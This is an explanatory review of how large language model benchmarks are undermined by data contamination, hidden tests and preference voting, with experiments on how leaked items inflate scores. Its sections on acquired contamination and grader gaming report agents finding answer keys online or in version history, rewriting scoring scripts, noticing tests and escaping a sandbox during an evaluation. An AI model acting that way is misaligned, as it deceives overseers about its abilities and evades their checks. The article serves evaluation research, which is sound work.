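# Data contamination, black-box operation and subjective preference in the evaluation of large language models

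## What does a benchmark score claim, and what are the three defects?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to generate text from an enormous body of existing text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Nobody can yet determine a model's abilities by examining its inner workings, so people compare models by testing them. The usual test is a benchmark, which is a set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Companies quote benchmark scores when they launch a model, and regulators use them too. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that several provisions of the European Union's AI Act rely on benchmarks, including those for deciding which general-purpose models carry systemic risk.

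This kind of testing draws three recurring complaints. Questions from public tests, and often their answers, end up in models' training data (data contamination). Outsiders cannot check a test whose questions the organisers keep secret (black-box operation). Rankings based on users' votes reflect what people like as well as what is correct (subjective preference).

### Training and testing a model

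A language model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers set these weights. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network text from across the internet. The network predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the prediction is wrong. This takes weeks or months. In post-training, the developer may train the model further on a smaller, specialised dataset, or reward it for outputs that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, for outputs that a program can verify. Developers typically alternate post-training with testing until they are satisfied, so test results shape a model well before anyone outside the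 company sees a score.

The simplest test item pairs a question with a reference answer. GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of grade-school word problems, has items roughly like this: a baker makes 6 trays of 12 rolls and sells 50 rolls, so how many remain? The harness, the software that runs the test, sends the question to the model, extracts the final number from the reply and compares it with the stored answer, 22. The model gets one point or none, and its score is the share of items it answers correctly. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% used this kind of exact matching for at least part of the grading. Some benchmarks give partial credit, and some have people or another language model grade the answers.

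Benchmarks are based on the old machine learning rule of training a model on one part of the data and testing it on the rest. A model may have memorized the answer to a question it has already seen, so only unseen questions show whether it learned something it can use elsewhere. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt recalls that researchers put their test data on the internet, although under statistical theory they should have locked it away. This did surprisingly little harm in image recognition. The ranking of models on ImageNet, the field's main benchmark in the 2010s, carried over well to other datasets, although the absolute accuracies did not. But language models train on the internet itself, so the evaluator no longer knows what a model saw before the test. Hardt compares the result to an exam in which a weaker student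 has crammed and a stronger one has not.

### From a sample of items to a capability

People use a benchmark score to infer how well a model will solve other problems that are new to it. Solving the benchmark's own problems, such as counting one baker's rolls, has little value in itself.

A benchmark score is the fraction of items that a model answers correctly. *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two quantities that people use this score for. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the particular questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is performance across the wider set of similar questions, and the score can only estimate it.

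Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 items correctly. If the items are a random sample of all questions of that type, the standard error of the 80% score is √(0.8 × 0.2/200), about 2.8 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval for generalized accuracy runs from roughly 74.5% to 85.5%. A rival that scores 82% did better on these 200 questions but may be no better on questions of that type in general. NIST shows with real models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

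The calculation also assumes that the items are a random draw, and when they aren't, the problem is more serious than a wide interval. Bean and colleagues found that 27.0% of benchmarks took at least some of their items from whatever source was convenient. One example they give is AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them is a poor guide to how it handles the same mathematics with large numbers. Contamination also breaks the assumption. If a model met the 200 items during training, its success on them may be very different from its success on possible items that were never written. The confidence interval doesn't reflect this, because it accounts only for the chance variation in a random draw. Adding another thousand leaked questions would narrow the interval without correcting the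 score.

Even a perfect estimate of generalized accuracy covers only questions like those in the benchmark, and the ability named in the benchmark's title must still be inferred from it. Suppose a driving examiner always uses the same quiet loop of streets. A learner who has rehearsed every turn will pass, and so will one who drives the loop well but would panic on a motorway. The examiner marks both drives correctly, but the marks are weak evidence that either learner can drive safely on ordinary roads, which is what a licence is supposed to mean. The test lacks what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the capability it is said to measure.

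The "construct" is the capability itself. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines it as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, researchers cannot measure directly. They have to infer it from indicators and check that the indicators correlate as expected. For example, benchmarks of mathematical reasoning should broadly agree with one another (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure. Of the articles that defined their target, nearly half used a definition that other researchers would contest.

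Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of its employees, although the six included the two models at the top of Epoch's own index of benchmark results. Contamination does not explain the whole gap between scores and practical ability. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give three reasons for the gap, of which only the first concerns exposure to the test: developers sometimes train models to the benchmark, designers often calibrate benchmarks against earlier models instead of against people, and designers favour tasks that are easy to grade.

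A broken inference from score to ability doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. An examiner who discovers that a learner had rehearsed the test route can no longer treat the drive as evidence that the learner can drive, but still has no evidence that the learner can't. Exposure must similarly be distinguished from inflation. Exposure means that a model has encountered a test item or material tied to it, while inflation is the part of the score that exists only because of the exposure. A model may have seen a question that it would have answered correctly anyway.

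### Three kinds of test, three charges

*LLM-Crowdsourced* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025; later retitled *League of LLMs*) divides existing evaluation methods into public tests, hidden tests and crowd voting, and argues that each has a characteristic defect.

Public tests such as GSM8K have fixed questions and standard answers that anyone can download. They are cheap, and any laboratory can repeat the result. Their alleged defect is contamination, because questions that have been on the internet for years are likely to be in the training data. Guo and colleagues add that many public tests are close to saturation, with several models near a perfect score, so the tests no longer tell strong models apart. Saturation can come from contamination or from real improvement, and the score alone is not enough to determine which.

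Hidden tests directly address contamination. The organisers write new questions and keep them secret, or publish them only after the evaluation. One current example is NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which scheduled its first tests for summer 2026. Developers submit a model, NIST runs it in a sequestered environment on data the developers have not seen, and NIST publishes the results. NIST says the sequestered environment is meant to reduce the risk of contamination. The first tasks involve images, so AITE is an example of the method more than of language testing. Outsiders have to trust the organiser, because they cannot find ambiguous questions or wrong reference answers themselves. Secrecy also does not improve construct validity, and NIST itself warns that results on AITE tasks should not be expected to resemble results on new data and tasks.

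Crowd voting has no fixed list of questions. The largest example is Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types any question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before learning which models they were. A statistical model turns the votes into a ranking. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues built the site partly because of contamination, but also because fixed tests rarely contain open-ended questions and many complex tasks have no agreed correct answer. Guo and colleagues emphasise subjective preference as the defect of this method. Voters tend to favour answers that are longer, contain emojis or are arranged in points, and the voters' questions vary widely in quality.

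Hidden tests and crowd votes were partly attempts to avoid contamination, but each introduced another defect. The defects can also occur in other kinds of test. Guo and colleagues concede that a hidden test can still leak or use questions drawn from public material, and that the risk persists as long as the questions stay the same. They also complain that Arena's core raw data, such as user inputs and model outputs, is not public, which makes crowd voting partly opaque as well. Preference also affects tests with fixed public questions whenever the grading depends on taste. Chiang and colleagues place the benchmarks MT-Bench and AlpacaEval in this group because their questions never change and a language model approximates human preference when it grades the answers.

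Chiang and colleagues' scheme is a better guide here than the three-way division because it separates where the questions come from (a static list or a live source) from what decides the score (a known correct answer or somebody's preference). On this scheme, "static" describes public tests and most hidden ones, whose items stay the same from one evaluation to the next, but not crowd voting, where every visitor brings a new question. Saying that "static benchmarks" suffer from contamination, black-box operation and subjective preference therefore conflates different kinds of test. The boundaries of the three-way division are also unclear. Guo and colleagues count evaluations on weekly problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, as hidden tests, while Chiang and colleagues count the same work as a live benchmark. "Live" seems the more natural label, since the contest problems are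 new each week and become public once the contest starts.

### Two meanings of "black box"

The term "black box" causes a different kind of confusion because researchers use it for both tests and models. When Guo and colleagues object to black-box operation, they mean tests whose questions, settings or records outsiders cannot inspect.

In the literature on auditing, "black box" describes access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as only the ability to send inputs to a system and study the outputs. White-box access includes the weights and internal computations. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built the system, including the training data. On these definitions almost every benchmark is a black-box method, even if its questions are public, because it uses only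 the model's answers. The paper lists ordinary test sets among the techniques for which black-box access is enough. GSM8K is therefore a black-box method in this sense, although it is a "white-box" evaluation in the other vocabulary.

Guo and colleagues have already mixed the two meanings. They cite the audit paper to support their case against hidden tests, arguing that a model's outputs alone are not enough for a rigorous evaluation. If that argument is right, it applies equally to public tests. The case against hidden tests has to rest on the simpler point that nobody outside can check the questions and the grading, and that point supports it well enough.

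A public test can be given to a closed model, one whose weights and training data the developer has not published. People outside the company can then read the questions but cannot check whether the training data contained them. This is why Casper and colleagues mention contamination among the problems that access to training data would help auditors avoid.

### Four criteria for a better test

From these complaints Guo and colleagues derive four criteria that an evaluation should meet.

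- Dynamic: each evaluation uses questions and answers fresh enough to limit contamination.
- Transparent: the methods are open, and anyone can reproduce the process and the results.
- Objective: individual preferences do not influence the standards or the results.
- Professional: the questions and answers are at or near the level of an average human expert in the field.

They argue that no existing method meets all four criteria, and propose one in which language models write the questions, answer them and grade one another. The first three criteria correspond to the three defects, and the fourth addresses a separate complaint about the quality of crowdsourced questions.

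The first two criteria are hard to satisfy together. Publishing a question lets others check it, but the question can then enter the next model's training data. Replacing it means the next model is tested on different questions, so the two models' scores are no longer directly comparable. The criteria also omit construct validity. An evaluation could use new, published, expert-level mathematics problems with indisputable answers, meet all four criteria, and still have the weakness of the AIME questions if its writers picked numbers that made the arithmetic easy.

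## How do test answers reach a model?

A model can pick up the answer to a question written yesterday, so fresh questions alone do not prevent leaks. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five routes by which information about an answer can reach a model. It orders them so that each route stays open after an evaluator has applied the usual remedy for the one before.

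The scheme classifies routes by whether the information reached the model in training or during the test. Training routes are further divided by what the information was about. The route is direct if it was about the test item itself, derivative if it was about the documents from which somebody wrote the item, temporal if it was about the event that later settled the answer, and distributional if it was about only the general type of item. When a model finds the answer during the test, the route is "acquired".

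An imaginary test item can illustrate all five. Researchers want to test whether a model can reason from medical evidence. They describe a patient with a rare disease, summarise the published findings on several genes, and ask which gene is responsible. The stored answer is gene B. A model can arrive at B by weighing the evidence or by already knowing the answer. Angulo and colleagues don't regard prior knowledge as contamination in itself. It is contamination here because the researchers want to measure reasoning. If they wanted to test whether the model knows the cause of the disease, having read about it would be a good way to pass.

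### The item itself

Test answers reach a model directly when the training data contains both the questions and their answers. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which introduces a search engine for exact text in very large collections, traces leaked items to four origins. Some benchmarks, including the 2024 AIME problems and SWE-bench, took their questions from the internet. SWE-bench consists of real software bugs, and OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes its Verified edition as "increasingly contaminated". Online quizzes and other benchmarks reuse items, including items from GSM8K. Blogs and papers quote items as examples, and some items coincidentally match text that was already online. Most leaked items appeared with the question and the correct answer together, in the benchmark's own wording. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati,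 Lucas and colleagues, 2026) adds that copies of a new benchmark spread quickly through repositories, forums and derived datasets, so a developer who excludes the original file may still train on the test.

*Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* is a public table of such searches. It lists 9.2% of the items in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, as present in a 2025 web crawl. The figure is 28.4% for DCLM-baseline, a filtered collection of web text made for training language models. For GPQA, the larger set of science questions that includes GPQA-Diamond, the figure in DCLM-baseline is 0.0%. Developers could have trained on this text, but they filter what they download, so an item's presence in a crawl doesn't prove that a particular model trained on it.

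A model can train on test questions even if its web crawl contains none. In July 2026, people examining a published training dataset found lightly rephrased GPQA-Diamond questions in it. The developers of an open German–English model had built the dataset from paraphrases of the training portions of 25 benchmarks. GPQA has no training portion, but the hosting site labels its entire test "train" by default, and the developers' software selected data by label. The model therefore trained on paraphrases of the test in English and in machine-translated German.

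The developers tracked benchmark scores during training but did not notice the contamination. During the late stage when the paraphrases entered the training data, the GPQA-Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4, while the score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, rose by 18.3 points. Nobody knows how much of the 11-point gain on GPQA-Diamond was inflation. The developers withdrew their GPQA scores and now address the cause by checking each dataset against a list of permitted portions. They also screen the training data for word sequences that overlap with the tests. Angulo and colleagues point out that rephrased items can evade such filters, so this screening is weaker protection against a repeat.

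Sometimes a model's output shows that a test leaked into its training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four base models, which have been through pre-training but not the later stages. Given a HumanEval problem, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered it and then wrote out the next four problems in the test, in order and with their reference solutions, although none of the four was in the prompt. One repeated the original's misspelling of "example" as "examble". Across the whole benchmark, the model reproduced 96.3% of the problems together with their solutions, compared with 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

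The remedy for direct exposure is to keep test items away from anyone who assembles training data or, if the items are already public, to find and remove them before training. Angulo and colleagues count exposure as direct if holding out the benchmark would have prevented it. They include paraphrases and translations because these could not have existed without the leaked item.

### The documents behind the item

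Suppose the researchers keep their gene question private, but they wrote it from a published case report that names gene B, and the report is in the training data. The model can recall the report without having seen the question. Angulo and colleagues consider this derivative route endemic in medicine, law and cybersecurity, where experts usually have to document a fact publicly before anyone can use it as a reference answer.

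Even private source material can leak this way. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, has its own benchmark, CursorBench, and trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI. Cursor disclosed in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that an earlier snapshot of its codebase had accidentally entered the training data, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. The company said the exact impact was unclear, left the benchmark out of its published results and removed the code from the training data for future models. It had resumed publishing CursorBench results by the release of Grok 4.7.

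The footnote mentions leaked code, not leaked questions, so the case best fits the derivative route. Cursor could have had the same problem even if it had guarded every test question. Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering it because they couldn't inspect the codebase or the training data.

The remedy is provenance control, in which the evaluator records which documents each item came from and checks whether the model could have trained on them. Searching for shared wording helps little because a question can have the same answer as its source without repeating its sentences. The evaluator can also write items that no single document answers. The gene question might combine a patient described in one paper with a laboratory result from another, so that even a model that had read both would still have some reasoning to do.

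### The outcome

Now suppose the researchers use only documents published before 2023, none of which identifies the gene. In 2024 a laboratory shows that it is gene B, and in 2025 a developer trains a model on text that includes the announcement. The researchers' sources all predate the discovery, so provenance control finds no problem, and if the question is newly written, a search for matching text finds none either. But the model can recall the discovery it is supposed to predict. Angulo and colleagues call this the temporal route and say it often affects forecasting tests and benchmarks built from old code.

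To keep test answers out of the training data, an evaluator can ask only about matters that were still unresolved when that data ended. An evaluator can also compare a model's scores on questions resolved before and after that date. Both methods depend on a cutoff date that the developer reports and outsiders usually cannot verify. Later rounds of training can also add newer information. Angulo and colleagues cite a finding by Zhang and colleagues that reformatting the questions was enough to create or remove the difference in scores between old and new items. They therefore treat the comparison as evidence rather than proof.

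### The familiar pattern

A question about a discovery made last week may still follow an old template. For example, when questions ask which gene is responsible, the answer may nearly always be the gene described at greatest length. A model trained on many such questions can choose that gene and ignore the evidence. Writing a question about a newer discovery doesn't prevent this if the author follows the same template.

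Evaluators can counter the distributional route by altering items in ways that should make no difference to somebody with the capability, such as renaming things, changing numbers or adding an irrelevant clause. They can also generate new items from a published procedure. Angulo and colleagues want evaluators to choose the alterations before scoring and to report results on both the original and altered items. If the score falls by more than chance would explain, they count this as evidence that the model relied on the pattern in the original items.

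*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a comparison of this kind on 89 programming tasks. The altered versions had either different requirements or different starting code.

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

The paper interprets these large falls as a sign that the models may be overfitted to particular benchmarks. But the altered tasks may simply be harder, and the models may have trained on the original tasks, which would be the direct route. A test could isolate the distributional route only if the original items were new as well. Angulo and colleagues use an example with the same weakness. They describe models that do well on newly written word problems and fail on altered ones, but the experiment they cite, by Mirzadeh and colleagues, altered questions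 from GSM8K, which had been public for years.

"Contamination" is a less natural word for the distributional route than for the others. People also learn by absorbing patterns, and a pupil who has practised long division hasn't cheated in a test of it. Angulo and colleagues accept that this route is hard to separate from poor construct validity. They count a case as distributional only when over-represented patterns in the training data are responsible. A developer can cause this deliberately by training a model on the kind of task that a benchmark uses. Such cases involve no leaked answer that could be removed, and Angulo and colleagues say that the route changes what the score measures instead of inflating it.

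### Answers found during the test

Newly generated test items with unfamiliar patterns offer no protection if the model can look up the answers. Evaluators increasingly test models as agents, which can do this by running commands, opening files or searching the web. Angulo and colleagues call this route acquired contamination.

The answer may already be in the files that the evaluator supplies. In many programming benchmarks, the agent has to repair a bug that people have since fixed, working from a copy of the project as it was before the fix. Software projects normally keep a version history, which records every change. If the evaluator copies the whole history, it includes the later fix, and the agent can read it with an ordinary command. The maintainers of SWE-bench documented loopholes of this kind in 2025. Angulo and colleagues also cite a finding by Gupta and colleagues that agents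 score lower when they lose access to later changes, but don't say how much lower. The evaluator has to delete the later history, because disconnecting the internet doesn't remove an answer that is already on the machine.

An agent with web access may find the benchmark itself. *Search time Contamination*, a 2025 paper from Scale AI, examined search agents on three benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA. For about 3% of questions, the agents found the question with its answer on Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmark datasets, and they often acknowledged this in their reasoning. Copying those answers could have raised a score by at most about 3 percentage points, and by less if the agents would have solved some of the questions anyway.

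Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, also looked for milder leaks. They distinguished between pages that reveal information about the benchmark, pages that reveal a question's context, and pages that state the answer. On six public benchmarks, they found that such leaks were widespread and could inflate performance by up to 4%, a modest amount but often larger than the gap between leading models.

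Angulo and colleagues regard cutting off network access as the main control. This is hard to apply to a research agent, because searching the web is part of the capability being tested. It is more practical to block the sites that host the answers, or to limit the agent's searches to a fixed collection of pages, and then to read the record of what it opened. Angulo and colleagues do not consider it enough to tell the agent not to look for the answers, because the test would then be valid only if the agent obeyed.

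Third, an agent may break through the barriers around the test. Models escaped their sandbox during an evaluation in July 2026, which shows that this can happen but not how often.

Acquired contamination happens during a particular run, so designers can't certify in advance that a benchmark is safe from it. The same benchmark can give a sound score when web search is off and a contaminated one when it is on. This route is usually the easiest to investigate, because the evaluator already has the agent's logs and doesn't need the developer's training data. Few evaluators report such checks in full, and in the same paper's audit of 41 documents, none addressed all five routes.

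### Does a held-out test close only the first route?

Angulo and colleagues' central claim is that a private, held-out test closes only the direct route. The gene example supports much of this. Keeping a question private doesn't remove the case report from the training data, undo the announcement of the discovery, change a familiar template or delete a fix from a version history.

Keeping a test private can't protect items that were public before they became part of it. If someone built a private benchmark from old AIME problems, models might still know every answer. Angulo and colleagues' definition of the direct route covers this case, since the items themselves are in the training data. But their boundary question places it outside that route, because holding the benchmark out would not have prevented the exposure. To prevent it, the items must be newly written as well as private.

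Test questions must also stay private while people use them. An evaluator who tests a closed model through its website sends the questions to the company that runs it. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate by Balloccu and colleagues that researchers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets this way. Al-Lawati and colleagues warn that even tests with restricted access may leak indirectly, for example through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another.

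The claim is too harsh in another respect, because holding a test out reduces some of the risk on the acquired and distributional routes, though it closes neither. An agent can't download an answer key that nobody has put online, so a held-out test would have prevented the Hugging Face finds. The agent could still find the source documents or read answers left in the test environment. Secrecy also makes it harder for a developer to create practice items that closely resemble the test, but this helps little if the test's format is familiar. An evaluator who reports only that the test was private leaves four of the five routes unaddressed.

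### Gaming the grader and noticing the test

Two other problems can make a score misleading without any answer leaking. The first is gaming the grader. Suppose a programming agent finds the script that will check its work. It could read the script to learn the expected outputs, or rewrite the script so that every answer passes. Angulo and colleagues count only the first action as contamination, because it gives the agent information about the answer. The second games the grader by changing how a finished answer is scored. Contamination and gaming the grader need different remedies. Hiding the expected outputs doesn't stop an agent from overwriting the result. To prevent that, the evaluator needs a scorer that the agent can't modify.

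The second problem is evaluation awareness, in which a model detects that it is being tested and may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Angulo and colleagues leave this out of their scheme because no information about the answer has reached the model. For example, a model that detects a mathematics test still has to solve the problems.

Some cases resemble grader gaming but fit the definition of contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* includes a test of Kimi-K3.1-Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark whose grading tests are hidden from the agent. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and doesn't mention vocal ranges. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, its answer included all four ranges that the hidden test checks. Vocal ranges are standard textbook material, so a single match could be an informed guess. But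 an automatic judge also flagged apparent knowledge of hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks during normal work, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi-K3. In a related investigation by Schaeffer and Räuker, Kimi K3.1 kept following a hidden rule after they had edited the task to contradict it. If the hidden rules came from training data, this is direct contamination rather than grader gaming, because the model didn't tamper with the scorer.

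## How much does exposure raise a score, and why?

Inflation depends on what share of the test items a model has seen and how much better it does on them than it would have without exposure. Suppose a model has seen a share c of the items, and answers a fraction m of those and a fraction a of the others correctly. Its score is cm + (1 − c)a, or a + c(m − a). If the model would have scored a on the whole test without exposure, the inflation is c(m − a).

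In an invented example, one model has seen none of a test and scores 70%. A second model, with a true accuracy of 64%, has seen 20% of the items and answers 95% of those correctly, so it scores 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 64 = 70.2%. Exposure raises its score by 0.2 × (95 − 64) = 6.2 points, which is enough to put it in first place.

Developers can produce a shift of about this size without using any test items. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes two training runs that continued from the same partly trained model. They differed only in whether 7% of the late pre-training data was instruction data, which developers usually save for post-training. The run with instruction data scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, a gap the report describes as large enough to reorder public leaderboards.

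A high rate of exposure doesn't necessarily inflate a score much. Since m can't exceed 100%, the inflation can't exceed c(100 − a). The 9.2% of MMLU items found in a 2025 web crawl could add at most 1.8 points to the score of a model that would get 80% without exposure, and at most 5.5 points for a model that would get 40%.

The formula assumes that seen and unseen items are equally hard. If the rival's seen items were easy enough that it would have answered 80% of them correctly without exposure, its score would still be 70.2%, but the inflation would be only 0.2 × (95 − 80) = 3 points. There is some evidence that the assumption fails in practice. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for problems equivalent to those in a Codeforces test set, and found that easier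 test problems were more likely to have an equivalent.

Measuring score inflation directly requires knowing what the same model would have scored without the exposure. Outsiders can't learn this for a closed model, so researchers train their own models and include test items in the training data of only some.

### How many copies does it take?

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test, which has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The models had between 34 million and 344 million parameters. Models of the same size trained on the same total amount of text, so the copies displaced ordinary text.

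Models that saw up to 10 copies of the test scored about as badly as models that saw none. Scores jumped at around 100 copies. Models this small can't solve competition problems, so their higher scores were nearly all inflation. But 100 copies is a lot of exposure. The test is about 1.4 million tokens long and the largest model trained on roughly 6.9 billion tokens, so 100 copies made up about 2% of its training text.

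Far less exposure is needed to raise scores on multiple-choice tests. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) mixed questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks into the training data of models with up to 1.6 billion parameters. They repeated some questions more often than others and kept 10,000 out. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, an amount known as "Chinchilla-optimal" after the model that popularised it.

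| Parameters | Questions never seen | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies were enough to raise the two larger models' scores by 15 points. For the 774-million-parameter model, a single copy of 10,000 questions would make up about 0.003% of the training data.

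The format of the test probably explains much of the difference. In multiple choice, a model only has to give the right option a higher probability than a few wrong ones. On MATH it has to write out a solution, and one wrong token can lead to further errors. If a model has a 99% chance of reproducing each token of a memorised solution, it reproduces 100 tokens without error about 37% of the time and 400 tokens about 2% of the time.

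Schaeffer and colleagues saw this fragility when they changed the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token. Raising the temperature to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. Accuracy fell most on longer solutions. With 316 copies, the largest model lost about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and practically all of it on solutions of 400.

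Their mathematical account defines the loss on each token as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. For most models, the loss on token t of a solution roughly follows E + A/t^α, so tokens get easier to predict as the solution goes on. The probability of reciting the whole solution is e raised to minus the sum of these losses. If E is above zero, every extra token adds at least E to the sum, so the probability falls exponentially with length. If E is close to zero and α is greater than 1, the sum stays finite, and the model can recite solutions of almost any length. If E is close to zero and α is at or below 1, the model can recite short solutions but eventually fails on long ones. Raising the temperature acts like lowering α, so it can make a model's recitation unreliable.

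### Can one copy beat unlimited computation?

A few copies did not raise scores on MATH, but even a single copy lowered the average loss on the reference solutions. Researchers often describe how loss falls during training with a scaling law, L = F + K/C^β, where C is the amount of computation. As C grows, the second term approaches zero, leaving F, the "irreducible" loss that further training on such data would not remove.

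For models trained without the test, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated F, the supposed floor on loss, at 3.594. This means the models gave the correct next token a probability of about 2.7% on (geometric) average. Almost all the models trained on even one copy of the test had a loss below that floor. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that one copy can lower the loss more than infinite computation on clean data. With 316 copies, F fell to 0.0347, a probability of about 97%.

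The conclusion depends on the curve continuing unchanged to infinity. The researchers fitted it to five very small models, none of which could do the mathematics. A much larger model that learned to solve the problems would probably predict the solutions far better, and no one could forecast that improvement from the losses of these five. It is safer to conclude that one copy leaves a measurable trace in a model long before it raises the score.

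### Do models forget what they saw?

Training on more fresh text weakens the effect of a leak. Bordt and colleagues found that 12 copies of the leaked test questions gave their smallest model an 18-point advantage when it trained on twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, but at 15 times that amount the advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

They then inserted questions only between the first and second Chinchilla amounts and continued training on clean text. After five further Chinchilla amounts, even questions the model had seen 144 times gave it no advantage. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), a replication, found the same forgetting, except that a statistically significant difference remained for the questions repeated 144 times. The paper tentatively attributes this to differences between the groups of questions.

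Forgetting also occurred in a larger model. Bordt and colleagues took a partly trained version of OLMo-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, and inserted four benchmarks into its training data four times each. Its scores rose by an average of 17 points. They then trained it on ordinary data for 13% of the remaining run, which removed 87% of the gain.

One cause of forgetting is weight decay. At every step, the usual training algorithm shrinks all the weights by a small fraction γλ, where γ is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. An early update's contribution to the weights is therefore multiplied by 1 − γλ at each later step. If γλ is 0.00003, for example, only about 5% of the contribution is left after 100,000 steps. In the experiments, models forgot faster than this calculation predicts, so Bordt and colleagues use it as a cautious guide to training runs that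 they can't afford to repeat. They estimate that Llama 3 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, had probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data by the end of training. The estimate is a heuristic, since early data can also affect the direction of later training.

Forgetting reduces score inflation less when the copies are spread out. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) inserted test sentences with their reference translations into pre-training data and measured the effect on machine translation in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches the reference. In one German–English case with 100 copies, an early spike of about 70 points shrank to about 40 after roughly 100,000 more steps. Copies spread evenly through training left the largest effect at the end, as Bordt and colleagues also found with questions. Developers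 usually shuffle their pre-training data, so natural leaks are more likely to be spread out than to come in an early batch followed by a long clean stretch.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, found a slightly different effect of timing. Their models forgot test items that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but memorised more when all the copies came in the last quarter than when the copies were spread throughout. The studies agree that early exposure matters least.

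A model that seems to have forgotten test items may still retain information about them. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained existing models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on another 25 billion tokens. They put five copies of the GSM8K test and of MBPP, a set of short Python problems, into the first 2 billion. By the end of this training, the contaminated models had almost no advantage over clean ones. But after post-training on separate practice problems, with no further test items, the advantage grew to more than 2 points in most cases and reached 4 in one. Bordt and colleagues studied only pre-training, so their results don't rule out the advantage returning after post-training.

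Developers can also introduce test items during post-training, when little new data follows. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) traces most of the score inflation in reasoning models to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and reports that further training did not make the models forget the test items. A short period of training that rewarded correct answers to test questions raised scores no more than rewarding correct answers to clean questions.

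### Memorisation or generalisation?

An exposed model may have memorized particular answers, or it may have learned something from them that also helps with other problems. Researchers can tell the two effects apart by testing the model on related items that were not in its training data.

Schaeffer and colleagues reworded some versions of the MATH problems but kept the numbers and answers, and in other versions they kept the wording but changed the numbers and answers. Models with up to 316 copies of the original test in their training data scored no higher than 0.04% on the reworded problems and zero on the renumbered ones. The models had memorised solutions without learning any mathematics they could use.

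Memorisation can even hide an improvement in ability. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate practice problems, those that had seen more than ten copies of the test got worse at predicting its solutions. But in 14 of 17 conditions, fine-tuning made the models better at predicting solutions to the renumbered problems. They were apparently learning some mathematics while forgetting the test.

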